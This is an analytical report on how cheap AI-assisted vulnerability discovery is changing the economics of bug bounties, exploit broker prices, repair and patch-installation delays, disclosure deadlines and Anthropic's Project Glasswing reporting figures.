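Google's monthly spending on these rewards rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, and it received about 13 more flaws a month. That is about $11,500 per extra flaw, although the mix of flaws also improved. Reports of flaws in products of global importance rose from about one every three months to more than three a month.

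Wang and colleagues are cautious about crediting the higher rewards. Two Google programmes that had not changed their reward tables also received reports of 11 per cent more flaws, and the statistical tests didn't establish that higher pay raised the overall total. The evidence that higher pay helped is strongest for the most important products. The higher rewards did not bring in more newcomers each month, but a small group of those who came were unusually productive. Wang and colleagues suggest that most participants come across flaws while using Google's products and would report them for modest sums, while a few professionals seek out the highest rewards.

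The main study ended in December 2024 because AI tools were about to make the results harder to interpret, so it is a good record of the market just before searching became cheap. Google was already receiving most of the easy flaws that people were willing to report, and paying more mainly brought in harder ones.

### When a search is worth the trouble

Suppose a programme pays *R* dollars to the first person who reports a real flaw. It costs a researcher *c* dollars to produce a report, search included, and the report has a probability *p* of being real. A researcher with no competitors should go ahead whenever

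*R* × *p* > *c*

This is the attacker's entry condition with the bounty replacing the stolen money. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* puts the average bounty at $1,090, and HackerOne said in April 2026 that about 25 per cent of findings were confirmed as exploitable. Rounding these to *R* = $1,000 and *p* = 1/4, a report is worth $250 on average to its sender, provided nobody else has reported the same bug first.

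Now suppose *m* people send in the same suspected flaw. Each has a 1/*m* chance of being first, so newcomers keep joining until the expected reward has dropped to the cost of searching, which happens when

*m* = *R* × *p* / *c*

Two people will report each suspected flaw if a report costs $125 to produce, and 50 will if AI cuts that cost to $5. In this example, the programme spends $100 checking the first report and $25 recognising each duplicate. The last column shows what happens if the programme then cuts its reward to $100.

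| | Report costs $125, reward $1,000 | Report costs $5, reward $1,000 | Report costs $5, reward $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of each suspected flaw | 2 | 50 | 5 |
| Checking per suspected flaw | $125 | $1,325 | $200 |
| Checking per confirmed flaw | $500 | $5,300 | $800 |
| Checking plus reward | $1,500 | $6,300 | $900 |
| Lowest chance of being real that is worth sending | 12.5% | 0.5% | 5% |

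In the middle column, the programme pays more than four times as much as before to learn about the same flaw. The last row shows that a guess with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being right becomes worth sending when its cost falls from $125 to $5, so the programme also receives many bad guesses.

Cutting the reward makes each confirmed flaw cheaper than it was before AI. But nobody will spend $200 looking for a flaw that pays $100, so the programme stops receiving reports of difficult ones. A single reward can't be low enough to discourage 49 duplicate reports of an easy flaw and high enough to pay for a long search. A company that wants difficult flaws has to raise the reward with difficulty, from very little for flaws everyone can find to a lot for those hardly anyone can.

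Real researchers don't know how many rivals they have, and bad reports harm their reputation. Software can also recognise many duplicates. HackerOne says that submissions grew 76 per cent in the year to March 2026, far less than 25-fold, and that the share confirmed held steady. That share would have fallen if weak guesses had flooded every programme.

Some individual programmes have fared worse than the average suggests. The software company Elastic used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year and saw a sharp rise in AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026. Its analysts spend most of their time on reports that they end up closing. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026), a set of slides by curl's lead developer, includes an example from the company Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, or about nine cents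 per finding. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

### Google's new prices

Bounty spending was still rising as AI tools spread. Google paid more than $17 million to over 700 researchers in 2025, over 40 per cent more than in 2024, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Almost $3 million of that went to four live events, where researchers filed about 384 reports. That is about $7,700 a report, or seven times HackerOne's average bounty. The main events were invitation-only, which is one way to offer high rewards without attracting many duplicate reports.

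In spring 2026 Google changed its prices in two directions. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* gives the new amounts:

- The top Android reward went from $1 million to $1.5 million. To earn it, a researcher has to take over the security chip in Google's Pixel phones without the owner doing anything, and the attack has to survive a restart.
- The basic reward for a memory error in Chrome became $500, with more for flaws that attackers can reach and exploit easily. Some Chrome rewards fell to a tenth of what they had been.
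- A full chain of exploits against Chrome still earns up to $250,000, or 500 times the basic reward.

Google also said it was favouring kinds of Android flaw that are hard for AI tools to detect. It expected its total payments to rise in 2026, even though individual payouts may fall (Paganini, 2026, *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*). Both changes fit the participation condition, under which a program pays little for flaws that cheap searches find and much more for the others.

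On 1 October 2026, Google's open-source bug bounty programme stopped accepting reports of flaws in the products themselves. It had paid between $100 and $31,337 for flaws in software that Google gives away, such as the programming language Go. *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Google as saying that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were not valid. The programme still accepts reports about the supply chain, meaning the systems that build and distribute the code. *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and meanwhile points researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements.

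Google could easily have afforded more $100 rewards, but the reports had overwhelmed its engineers and the open-source maintainers who review them, and a bigger reward budget would have made that worse. By sending people to the patch programme, Google is in effect offering to pay for fixes instead of discoveries.

### Programmes that stopped paying

curl ended its cash rewards on 1 February 2026 and left HackerOne at the same time. In his slides Stenberg takes apart a typical bad report, in which the faulty function didn't exist, the crash never happened and the debugging session was made up. After the rewards ended, reports came back in large numbers, but few of them were inventions. They were mostly well written and technically correct, though often wrong about whether a bug threatened security, and people running the same tools sent in duplicates.

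The money may have attracted the fakes, but AI tools were also improving quickly in those months, so the fakes might have dwindled anyway. The episode does show that cash was not the main reason people searched curl. *R* also includes reputation and, for a security company, advertising. AISLE, which sells AI-based searching, promotes itself with an article about finding six curl vulnerabilities after OpenAI and Anthropic had found none. Removing a bounty does not reduce these other rewards, and the maintainers still have to check the reports.

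Other programmes tried to choose who could report to them, or closed:

- The code-hosting company GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July, as Hale (2026) describes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*. GitHub also asks for a working proof before anyone submits a report, and has changed how it rewards low-risk findings.
- The Internet Bug Bounty, which rewarded flaws in widely used open-source software, stopped taking new reports.
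- Superthread closed its programme and Winston AI closed its public one temporarily, according to Splunk, whose post promotes a way of using AI to sort reports.

Asking for a proof raises *c* for people sending guesses and makes each report easier to check. It is less effective against someone whose model can also build the proof, as Unit 42's system already does. Private schemes limit *m* directly, but they lose some of the variety that Maillart and colleagues thought made bounties worthwhile, because a talented newcomer has to get noticed somewhere else first.

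### Broker prices

Brokers' advertised offers are the only regular public information about what attackers' suppliers pay for exploits. Pesoli and colleagues list the 2024 offers of one broker, Crowdfense. Ondrej Vlcek of AISLE gives more recent figures in an undated article but doesn't name the brokers.

| Target | Crowdfense, 2024 | Vlcek's current figures |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | $5–7 million | $7–9 million for the top of the market |
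| Android | up to $5 million | Not stated separately |
| Chrome | up to $3 million | $3 million |
| Safari | up to $3.5 million | $3 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3–5 million | Not stated separately |

Crowdfense's 2024 offers were about three times Google's current top reward for Android and about twelve times its top reward for Chrome. Google tells researchers who complain about the gap that brokers are also paying for their silence, and that buyers may use the exploit against activists and dissidents.

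In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek uses these prices to argue that high-end discovery is not getting cheaper. He reports that the top offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019, and argues that prices should have dropped if AI were making good flaws plentiful. Instead, he says, cheap tools have made the flaws that everyone can find worthless, because everyone finds them at once, and have made the rest more valuable. Vlcek also notes that the limit of what tools can find keeps moving, as each better tool uncovers flaws that nobody could find before.

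AISLE sells the kind of discovery that Vlcek says is scarce, and the prices support his claim less strongly than he suggests. The top price rose from $2.5 million in 2019 to $7 million in 2024, or about 23 per cent a year. Since then it has risen by at most 13 per cent a year, and not at all if the correct current price is $7 million. Browser prices are flat or slightly down. These are maximums advertised by different brokers, so small differences mean little, but the sharpest rise came before AI models could search for vulnerabilities well.

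Stable or rising prices could have several causes. Pesoli and colleagues cite reporting that prices rose as the big companies made their products harder to attack, so that attacks take more time and more exploits per chain. How long an exploit lasts also matters. The exploits in the RAND data lasted 6.9 years on average, and a $7 million exploit that lasted that long would cost about $1 million per year of access. If defenders using AI now found such flaws within a year, the same price would buy about a seventh as much access. An unchanged offer could therefore mean that iPhone users have become much safer. If the demand for spying is unchanged, a higher price also means that fewer attackers can afford to spy, though Vlcek treats high prices as a measure of the danger to defenders.

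The iPhone is also unrepresentative of other software. Vlcek himself says that the worst flaw for an ordinary company is likely to be in something like its remote-access equipment or file-transfer program. The most damaging cases have often involved ordinary mistakes in dull products, such as MOVEit, a file-transfer program through which attackers breached thousands of organisations. Cheaper searching could make those flaws much easier to find without changing the price of an iPhone exploit.

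Pesoli and colleagues expect prices to split by quality, with unchecked candidate reports becoming nearly worthless, well-evidenced reports that help a maintainer make the repair earning a premium, and complete attack chains remaining a separate and expensive market. Vlcek would agree about the unchecked reports and the attack chains. But Pesoli and colleagues want defenders to pay for checking and repair, while Vlcek wants them to pay for flaws that nobody else can find, because a defender using the same public model as an attacker only finds what the attacker finds.

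Google's new rewards support the prediction of a split, but only partly support the idea of a premium for helpful reports. For most Android flaws, Google strongly encourages people to include a proposed fix. For Chrome, it says its own tools now help explain bugs and suggest fixes, so it wants short reports containing little more than a way to reproduce the problem. If other companies build similar tools, drafting an explanation and a patch will soon take little more work than producing a candidate flaw. Proof would still be worth paying for, as would flaws that a company's own searches miss. Volunteer projects without such tools may value a finished fix for much longer, but they rarely set rewards.

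### Signs of a new balance

The bounty market has not settled. Lee (2026), in *Navigating the AI Wave*, reports that HackerOne had its busiest quarter ever between July and September, though the proportion of useful reports was improving. HackerOne (2026) says that organisations now fix critical flaws 61 per cent faster than two years ago, yet the backlog of valid, unfixed findings has grown by 131 per cent. Under the participation condition, the market would balance when the expected reward had fallen to the cost of searching for each kind of flaw, so that nobody had a reason to send more reports or fewer. The backlog also has to stop growing, since a company that can't fix the flaws it has already paid for gains little from buying more.

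Signs of such a balance would include Google reopening its open-source programme in 2027 and then leaving the terms alone for a year or more. Submissions would level off while rewards stayed the same. Programmes would publish their duplicate rates, and those rates would stop rising. Raising a reward would again bring in more difficult flaws, as it did in 2024, without a matching rise in rejected reports. For brokers, the useful measures would be the price of exploits and how long they last before someone fixes the flaw.

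A fall in submissions would prove little by itself, because a programme can get fewer reports by refusing to accept them.

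## How long repairs take to write and install

HackerOne's customers fix critical flaws much faster than they did two years ago, yet their backlog of unfixed ones has more than doubled. Larger records from other companies show the same pattern. Dividing repair delay into three stages helps explain it: writing the fix, releasing it in a version users can install, and installing it. Different people usually handle each stage, so speeding up one may do little to reduce the total delay.

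### Writing and releasing

The best data on how long repairs take to write come from fuzzing records. The median time to a fix was two days for OSS-Fuzz bugs and 33 days for the kernel bugs found by syzbot. Both figures exclude unfixed bugs.

Comparable figures for release times are scarce. curl took 28 days from report to release for August's minor flaw and 29 days for the serious one that Luna Tong reported in September. Confirming the serious flaw took only hours, so most of the 29 days probably went to testing and waiting for a release date.

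Companies can also release on time and leave the flaw in. In a survey by Root (2025), a security vendor, 45 per cent of respondents said they at least sometimes release software with known flaws of high or critical severity, and 60 per cent said they had delayed more than one release in the past year because of security findings. Root has an interest in making the problem look large, but the survey shows that companies do both.

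### Fixes that miss the release

Many projects support several versions at once. Developers make changes on the *main branch*, the copy of the code that will become the next version, and then *backport* important fixes by copying them into the versions people already use.

Roi Nisimi, a researcher at Orca Security, has been looking for projects that failed to backport security fixes. He told Bressers (2026), in *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, that the maintainers generally knew they were fixing a security flaw, and often put the security advisory's number in the description of the change, but the fix never reached the latest release. Only the maintainers know which versions they still support, so backporting is largely manual work. Some projects have a label that should trigger an automatic backport, but nobody applies it, or the automation fails.

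An attacker has very little searching to do in these cases. The project's public history contains the repair, often with a note that it concerns security, while people running the newest release believe they are up to date. Nisimi says an automated scan found thousands of these gaps, some involving serious flaws in popular projects. That is his own count, and maintainers might dismiss many of them. If one in nine were valid, as in curl's November batch, there would still be hundreds.

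Old versions may never get a repair. Once a version reaches its end of life, maintainers usually stop checking whether new flaws affect it. Plate (2025) gives the example of a 2023 flaw in Apache Tomcat, a widely used web server. Version 8.0 had already reached its end of life, so the maintainers neither checked nor fixed it. Someone still running version 8.0 might see that it wasn't listed as affected and conclude that it was safe.

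### Installing

The telecoms company Verizon publishes a yearly report on data breaches, using records from police forces, incident-response firms and security companies. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes data on how more than 13,000 organisations handled the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the organisations had fully fixed 26 per cent of these flaws, down from 38 per cent a year earlier, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Verizon's analysts blame the growing number of vulnerabilities. AI searching can't explain much of the change, because the data predate the latest models, as Verizon (2026) notes in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds*.

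The security company Qualys scans its customers' machines for unfixed flaws. It gave Verizon more than a billion records, each tracking one KEV flaw on one machine. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* gives the share of these records still open at set times after CISA listed the flaw. Each year in the table runs from November to October.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
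| Open after 7 days | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
| Open after 28 days | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Open after 91 days | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| Open after 364 days | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |
| Total records | 68.7 million | 120.8 million | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |

In the 2025 data, organisations had closed 91 per cent of the records by the end of the period, whereas Verizon reports that 26 per cent of flaws were fully fixed. The figures differ because Verizon seems to count a flaw as fully fixed only when an organisation has dealt with it on every affected machine. Another 16 per cent of the flaws were untouched, and the remaining 58 per cent were fixed on only some machines. If every machine had an independent 91 per cent chance of getting a fix, an organisation with 15 affected machines would fix all of them only about a quarter of the time. Verizon's measure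 is the better guide to whether an attacker can still get in, since one machine may be enough. Qualys's measure, the share of records closed, shows how many machines remain open to attack.

Repair times also differ widely between kinds of equipment. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* reports that organisations took 36 days to fix half of their flaws on Windows computers and 369 days on network appliances. In Qualys' data, organisations took 263 days on average to fix one flaw in the software that runs Cisco's network equipment. Restarting a router may disconnect an office, whereas Microsoft can update a Windows computer overnight.

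Installing every update immediately would bring a different risk. Attackers sometimes slip malicious code into a new version of a legitimate library, and anyone who updates on the first day gets it before someone notices. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that half of organisations use third-party libraries within a day of their release. The study covered tens of thousands of applications, according to Toomey's *Key learnings from the 2026 State of DevSecOps study*. A company that waits a few days avoids some of these attacks, but its machines stay exposed for longer to the flaws those updates fix.

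### How a steady median hides unfixed flaws

Between 2024 and 2025 the number of records grew by 78 per cent, while the median time from detecting a flaw to fixing it stayed at nine days. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, takes this to mean that defenders worked as fast as before but their workload grew beyond what they could handle.

The nine-day median covers only the flaws that somebody fixed. Suppose a hospital has 100 vulnerable machines one year and fixes 96 of them, half of those within nine days. The next year it has 178 and fixes 162, again half within nine days. The median is unchanged, but the number of vulnerable machines left over has risen from 4 to 16. (These are the closure rates in the Qualys data, scaled down.)

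The average time to a fix fell from 32 days to about 24, but some of that improvement could be spurious. The average includes only machines that were eventually fixed, so it looks better if a machine that would have taken 200 days to fix is never fixed at all.

Counting the unfixed machines gives a more accurate picture. Based on a smooth curve through the 7-day and 28-day figures in the table, half of the machines had the fix by about day 12 in 2024 and about day 17 in 2025. Patching slowed, but only to roughly its 2023 speed, and organisations closed four times as many records in 2025 as in 2023.

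Verizon's analysts suggested that the data might be a first measurement of a "speed of light" for repair, a limit on any process that depends on people approving and scheduling changes. Their best evidence is that the share of flaws still open a week after detection stayed between 58 and 64 per cent in all four years. But this steady share does not suggest that teams ran out of capacity. If a team could handle only a fixed number of repairs, an eightfold increase in load would have greatly reduced the share it repaired in the first week. Organisations more likely install updates on a schedule, and one scheduled update fixes a thousand machines almost as easily as ten. In that case, 78 per cent more records would mean much less than 78 per cent more work, and a company could shorten the wait by changing its schedule.

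More than half of the decline in the 7-day figure reflects fewer repairs made before CISA listed the flaw, which is when the seven days begin. Organisations had already fixed 16.6 per cent of the records by then in 2024, but only 12.1 per cent in 2025. Defenders may have been slower to act without a warning, or CISA may have listed flaws sooner after their fixes came out. Measured from detection, the share still open after a week rose by only two percentage points. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has a commercial interest in finding a limit that no human team can beat.

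### The flaws that stay unfixed

*Remediation coverage* is the number of vulnerabilities fixed divided by the number identified. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, wants software makers to calculate it when they decide to release a product. The calculation would show what share of the known flaws they have fixed and how many they are about to ship.

Sistany counts a flaw as identified once someone has confirmed it, removed duplicates and tied it to the release in question, which keeps raw scanner output out of the total. A flaw counts as fixed only when it is gone from the product, so a workaround doesn't qualify.

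The ratio is easy to manipulate. A company that knows of 200 flaws and fixes 130 has a coverage of 65 per cent. If it had switched off a scanner that found 50 of the unfixed flaws, it would have reported 87 per cent for the same product. Sistany therefore wants companies to publish the scope of their scans beside the ratio, and concedes that the formula does not prevent cheating.

Sistany argues that fixing 60 of 100 flaws removes less than 60 per cent of the danger, because teams fix the easiest flaws first. A flaw is hard to fix when the repair changes how the parts of a system fit together or touches something everything else relies on, and a flaw in such a place tends to be valuable to an attacker for the same reasons. If ten of the 100 flaws are worth attacking and seven of those are among the 40 hardest to fix, fixing the easiest 60 leaves seven of the ten in place, while fixing 60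 at random would leave four on average.

The correlation is loose, as Sistany admits. Memory errors in code that reads untrusted files are often easy to fix and very valuable to attackers. If most of the ten dangerous flaws were of that kind, fixing the easy ones first would remove a disproportionate share of the danger. In the kernel data, bugs whose cause lay in another part of the code took longer to fix. This supports half of the argument, but it doesn't show that attackers prefer those bugs.

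The list of unfixed flaws is worth stealing, because an attacker can learn from it which flaws are real, how serious they are and how to reproduce them. It is usually kept in the same issue tracker as everything else. Cheap scanning makes the list longer. The flaws on it also become more expensive to fix once they ship, because they then need backports and customer upgrades.

No software maker publishes its coverage at release, so there is no direct evidence for any of this. Sistany uses Verizon's 26 per cent as a stand-in, while acknowledging that it measures customers installing other people's fixes, not developers writing their own. The figure is probably still useful as an upper bound. If organisations leave most KEV flaws at least partly unfixed when attackers are using them and a public catalogue lists them, flaws known only to the vendor are unlikely to be fixed more often.

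### What AI-written fixes can speed up

If AI made fixes as cheap as candidate reports, coverage might improve without other measures. Sistany cites recent research systems that produce a *plausible patch* for more than 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in benchmarks of C and C++ programs. A patch is plausible if it stops the original attack and the program still passes its existing tests.

A plausible patch can still be wrong. Suppose an image viewer crashes on certain very large pictures. A patch that refuses every picture above a modest size would stop the crash and pass the tests if none of them used a large picture, but users could no longer open valid large pictures. A patch can also block the one attack the researcher wrote and leave another route open. The benchmarks contain flaws that someone has already located and that have a reliable trigger and good tests, so they measure repair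 on the easiest cases.

Sellers of repair tools advertise that developers accept 60 to 70 per cent of the suggested fixes. That is closer to what matters, but customers who bought a tool are already inclined to trust it. The share of AI-written security fixes that open-source maintainers merge and don't have to correct later would be a better measure. Good public data on that don't seem to exist yet, even though AI companies now attach proposed patches to many of their reports. Maintainers still have good reason to read these patches carefully, because the fix suggested in one curl report would have introduced a vulnerability.

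How much faster writing would help depends on the project. A rough sum for a project like curl is two days to write a fix, 26 more to release it and 43 for an organisation to install it everywhere, or 71 days. Instant patches would save 3 per cent of that. If writing took 33 days, as for syzbot's kernel bugs, the total would be 102 days and instant patches would save about a third. (Medians from different sources don't strictly add up, and Verizon's 43 days starts when a scanner detects the flaw.)

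Sistany thinks the expensive steps are mostly the other ones: working out what a change might break, backporting it to every supported version, scheduling the release and getting customers to upgrade. A survey of 308 people who work on security in companies and open-source projects gives this some support. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that the most common reason for putting off a fix was the risk of breaking something, at 28 per cent, ahead of lack of time, at 22 per cent. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source security, and the article's writer runs a company that helped pay for the survey.

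Fear of breakage is partly a testing problem, though, and AI can write tests. Sistany agrees that predicting breakage and automating backports are solvable problems that get too little attention. Nisimi used a tool to scan thousands of projects for missing backports, and a similar tool could presumably prepare them.

Sistany acknowledges that nobody has published a breakdown of repair costs. If writing code accounts for most of them, the claim that it does not set the pace of repairs is wrong. Writing code could well dominate in a volunteer project that supports a single version and has a long queue of reports, since its maintainers have few releases to coordinate but nobody to share the coding. Even there, automated repair would clear the easy flaws first, leaving flaws that are harder to fix on average.

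### Shorter deadlines

Someone who finds a flaw in software they can't fix can still decide when to publish it. From 1 January 2027, Anthropic will publish flaws of high or critical severity 30 days after reporting them, instead of 90, and all others after 45. It is making the change because, according to its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), models can now help write fixes and a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another. Anthropic says it is already seeing more of these rediscoveries but gives no figures.

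Rescorla's pooled curve implies that somebody else finds a given flaw at a rate of about 22 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery is 6 per cent within 90 days and 2 per cent within 30 days, so cutting the deadline from 90 days to 30 hardly matters. If AI made discoveries come ten times as fast, those chances would be 46 and 18 per cent, and repairing a flaw within 30 days would avoid a good deal of danger.

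A shorter deadline's benefit depends on maintainers meeting it. If they need 60 days, the old 90-day limit would leave about a one-in-three chance that somebody else found the flaw before the fix came out, even at the faster rate. Under the new policy, the flaw becomes public on day 30, and anyone can exploit it for a month before the fix is ready. A shorter deadline helps people who use software from companies that can speed up, but may hurt those who rely on projects that can't. Zorz (2026) reports in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* that some serious flaws have already remained unfixed past the 90-day limit. Anthropic is giving those maintainers 30 more days before it publishes.

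To soften the effect, Anthropic will agree separate timetables for flaws in critical infrastructure or internet standards, attach a patch where it can, and settle on a manageable pace before sending many reports to one project. The deadlines don't cover AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from its free scanning service. Once a fix is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days, down from 45, before publishing the full technical details. In the Qualys data, about a third of machines still lacked the fix 28 days after CISA listed a flaw, so many users will still be exposed when the details appear.

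CISA has focused on getting repairs installed faster. Its June directive, 26-04, gives US agencies a deadline for every combination of the four risk factors. There are 16 combinations and five tiers, according to Tenable. The deadlines are 3 days (including weekends), 14 days, 60 days or the next system upgrade, as 陳 (2026) reports in *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* for the Taiwanese news site iThome. Agencies were given 180 days, until 7 December, to apply the directive in full, so it is too early to say whether they can comply.

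The "fix on system upgrade" tier sets no date for repairs. Agencies must fix such a flaw at the system's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. Sistany thinks CISA is right to set priorities, because agencies would ignore an order to fix everything promptly. But three of the four factors (whether the system is reachable from the internet, whether attackers have already used the flaw and whether they can automate the attack) are estimates of how likely someone is to find and use the flaw. Those estimates become less reliable as the cost of searching falls. A deep flaw in an internal system goes to the bottom of the queue, and since the criteria are public, attackers can work out where such flaws are likely to remain.

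Some deadlines are already only days long. On Tuesday 27 October 2026, DiMolfetta (2026) reported that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had given federal agencies until Thursday to address flaws in PHP, a language that runs many websites. Attackers were already exploiting the flaws, but it was unclear how many attacks had succeeded.

Under 26-04, unusually, the deadline runs from when CISA lists the flaw as exploited or when an agency's own scanners find it, whichever comes first. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers makers of digital products, instead ties its deadlines to attacks. From 11 September 2026, according to Sistany's account of the timetable shortly before that date, a maker has to send authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. This duty also covers products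 already on sale. The Act's requirements to fix flaws don't apply until 11 December 2027, and a maker that finds a flaw itself and decides not to fix it has nothing to report until someone exploits it.

A compliance specialist objected to Sistany that makers would fix their known flaws early to avoid having to send that 24-hour warning. Sistany accepts that this would change the order in which makers fix flaws, but says it would not give them more engineers. It would also favour the shallow flaws that outsiders are most likely to find. Extending the duty to every flaw a maker knows about would encourage makers to stop looking, since that would be the easiest way to comply. CISA avoids this problem because the agencies' scanners report to a dashboard automatically, so an agency that looks less is easy to spot. Software makers have no similar automatic reporting to regulators.

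The people who catalogue flaws are falling behind too. The US National Vulnerability Database takes entries from the CVE list and adds details such as severity scores, which many organisations use to decide what to fix first. *Security Stagflation*, from the Center for Internet Security, describes how NIST, which runs the database, has stopped trying to do this promptly for every entry. Submissions grew by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 the analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries, about 45 per cent more than in any previous year, but still fell further behind. Entries outside the priority groups, which include software the government classes as critical, are still listed, but with no date for adding the details. Tenable notes that CISA publishes its own ratings for every CVE on three of the four factors in its directive, so federal agencies can still decide what to fix first.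 A small firm whose scanner ranks flaws by the database's scores may have no scores for these entries.

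## How large vendors and volunteer projects coped with AI findings

In April 2026 Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that AI had found, and it made 423 security fixes in total that month. A few weeks later curl's security team spent hours on five findings from Anthropic's Mythos model and accepted one. By autumn curl's maintainers said they were near the limit of what they could manage, though they had far fewer flaws to fix than Mozilla.

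### What Mozilla had that curl lacked

The search of Firefox with Opus 4.6 a few months earlier had found 22 vulnerabilities, about a twelfth of the April total. Other large vendors also released many security fixes that spring. Stenberg's October slides list 127 for Chrome, up from 30; at least 52 from Apple, up from 20; a near-record 167 from Microsoft; and at least 450 from Oracle. AI didn't find all of these, and the list doesn't identify the ones it did.

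Crash reports suit an organisation with a paid security team. If a report includes a small file that triggers the crash, a machine can run the file, check whether the program stops in the same place as a known bug, and discard repeats. A person then decides how serious the bug is and passes it to whoever owns the code. The same file later shows whether the fix works. Firefox also updates itself on most users' machines, so Mozilla can write a fix, release it and get it installed for most users. curl's maintainers can write and release a fix, but must then wait for distributors and device makers to pass it on.

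If flaws in Firefox were getting scarcer and Mozilla kept searching as hard with a model at least as good, later releases would contain fewer fixes. Up to the spring, the number of fixes rose in both Firefox and Chrome. Better models and more searching probably explain most of that rise, so we can infer little from it about how many flaws remain.

### From candidate to fix in Project Glasswing

Since 7 April 2026, Anthropic's Project Glasswing has given selected companies and open-source organisations access to Mythos so that they can search critical software for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also searches open-source code itself and reports what it finds. Outsiders can measure only Anthropic's own searches. As Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, the vulnerabilities that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products never appear in Anthropic's public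 records.

A candidate, in Anthropic's glossary, is any distinct crash or suspicion that Claude produced, before anyone has looked at it. From there a finding can take one of two routes. On the first, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and writes the report. On the second, Anthropic sends the finding to the maintainers without that independent check, sometimes because they have asked for everything. The Anthropic dashboard for 2 November gives the numbers at each step:

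- Claude had produced 37,966 candidates.
- The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real.
- Maintainers had received 1,862 reports by the first route and 3,225 by the second, which makes the total of 5,087 across 680 projects.
- Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of those reports.
- Anthropic knew of 629 fixes.

So nearly two thirds of the reports went out without an independent check, and the 94 per cent rate of valid findings applies only to the sixth of all candidates that the firms have reviewed. About 4,100 findings that the firms had confirmed had not gone out by the first route. Some were duplicates or bugs that nobody was likely to fix, but Anthropic says many real ones are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them.

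The next table shows how the numbers have changed. The figures for candidates and for August come from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, and from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026).

| | 22 May | 26 August | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | – | 5,008 | 6,376 |
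| Judged real | – | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | – | 5,087 |
| Known fixes | 97 | 421 | 629 |

Maintainers fixed about 3.4 of these flaws a day between May and August and about 3.1 a day after that, while the number of reports more than tripled over the whole period. At three a day, the 4,458 reports without a known fix would take about four years to clear. That is a crude projection, since many of the reports are recent, some describe bugs that maintainers will decide to leave alone, and Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix. But a steady rate of repair as reports increase is what one would expect if maintainers were already working at capacity.

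Anthropic has the same problem one step earlier, when candidates are reviewed. Between the last two dates, Claude produced 11,813 new candidates and the firms reviewed 1,368, or about one for every nine produced.

### The dispute over 217 and 629

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) presents the same program as a failure. Patrick Garrity, who wrote it, compares 37,966 findings with the 217 that Anthropic has marked as fixed, only 15 more than in September. He also points to 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and asks how the share of valid findings could have risen from 90.8 to 94.2 per cent while so many were being removed.

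Cornelißen and EconoTimes both object that these numbers describe different stages. A candidate is a guess awaiting a check, so a maintainer can't have fixed it unless someone has reported it. Much depends on which number goes on the bottom of the fraction:

| Fixes | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 217 | All 37,966 candidates | 0.6% |
| 629 | All 37,966 candidates | 1.7% |
| 629 | The 5,087 reported flaws | 12.4% |
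| 629 | The 3,635 acknowledged reports | 17.3% |

The last two rows measure how maintainers deal with what they receive, and Garrity's figure is the wrong one for that. But dividing by candidates is a fair way to measure how much of Anthropic's searching has made anybody safer. The defence that most candidates are unreviewed also raises a problem, because if those candidates were real as often as reviewed ones, Anthropic would be holding more than 25,000 real flaws that it has told no maintainer about. The true number is probably lower, because Anthropic sends its most serious findings for review first.

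The figures 217 and 629 differ because they come from two records that Anthropic keeps for different purposes. The 629 comes from the dashboard, where Anthropic counts a flaw as "patched upstream" if maintainers fixed it after receiving the report, whether or not they replied. The 217 comes from the *ledger*, a public list with an entry for each finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. An entry begins as a *hash*, a string of characters computed from the finding's details. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the flaw, but once Anthropic publishes the details, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that they haven't changed. The project's name appears only when the disclosure period is over.

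The ledger's 7,349 entries, which VulnCheck describes as "made public", are therefore mostly hashes. They seem to break down like this:

| Ledger entries on 2 November | Number |
|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers (217 of them marked fixed) | 5,087 |
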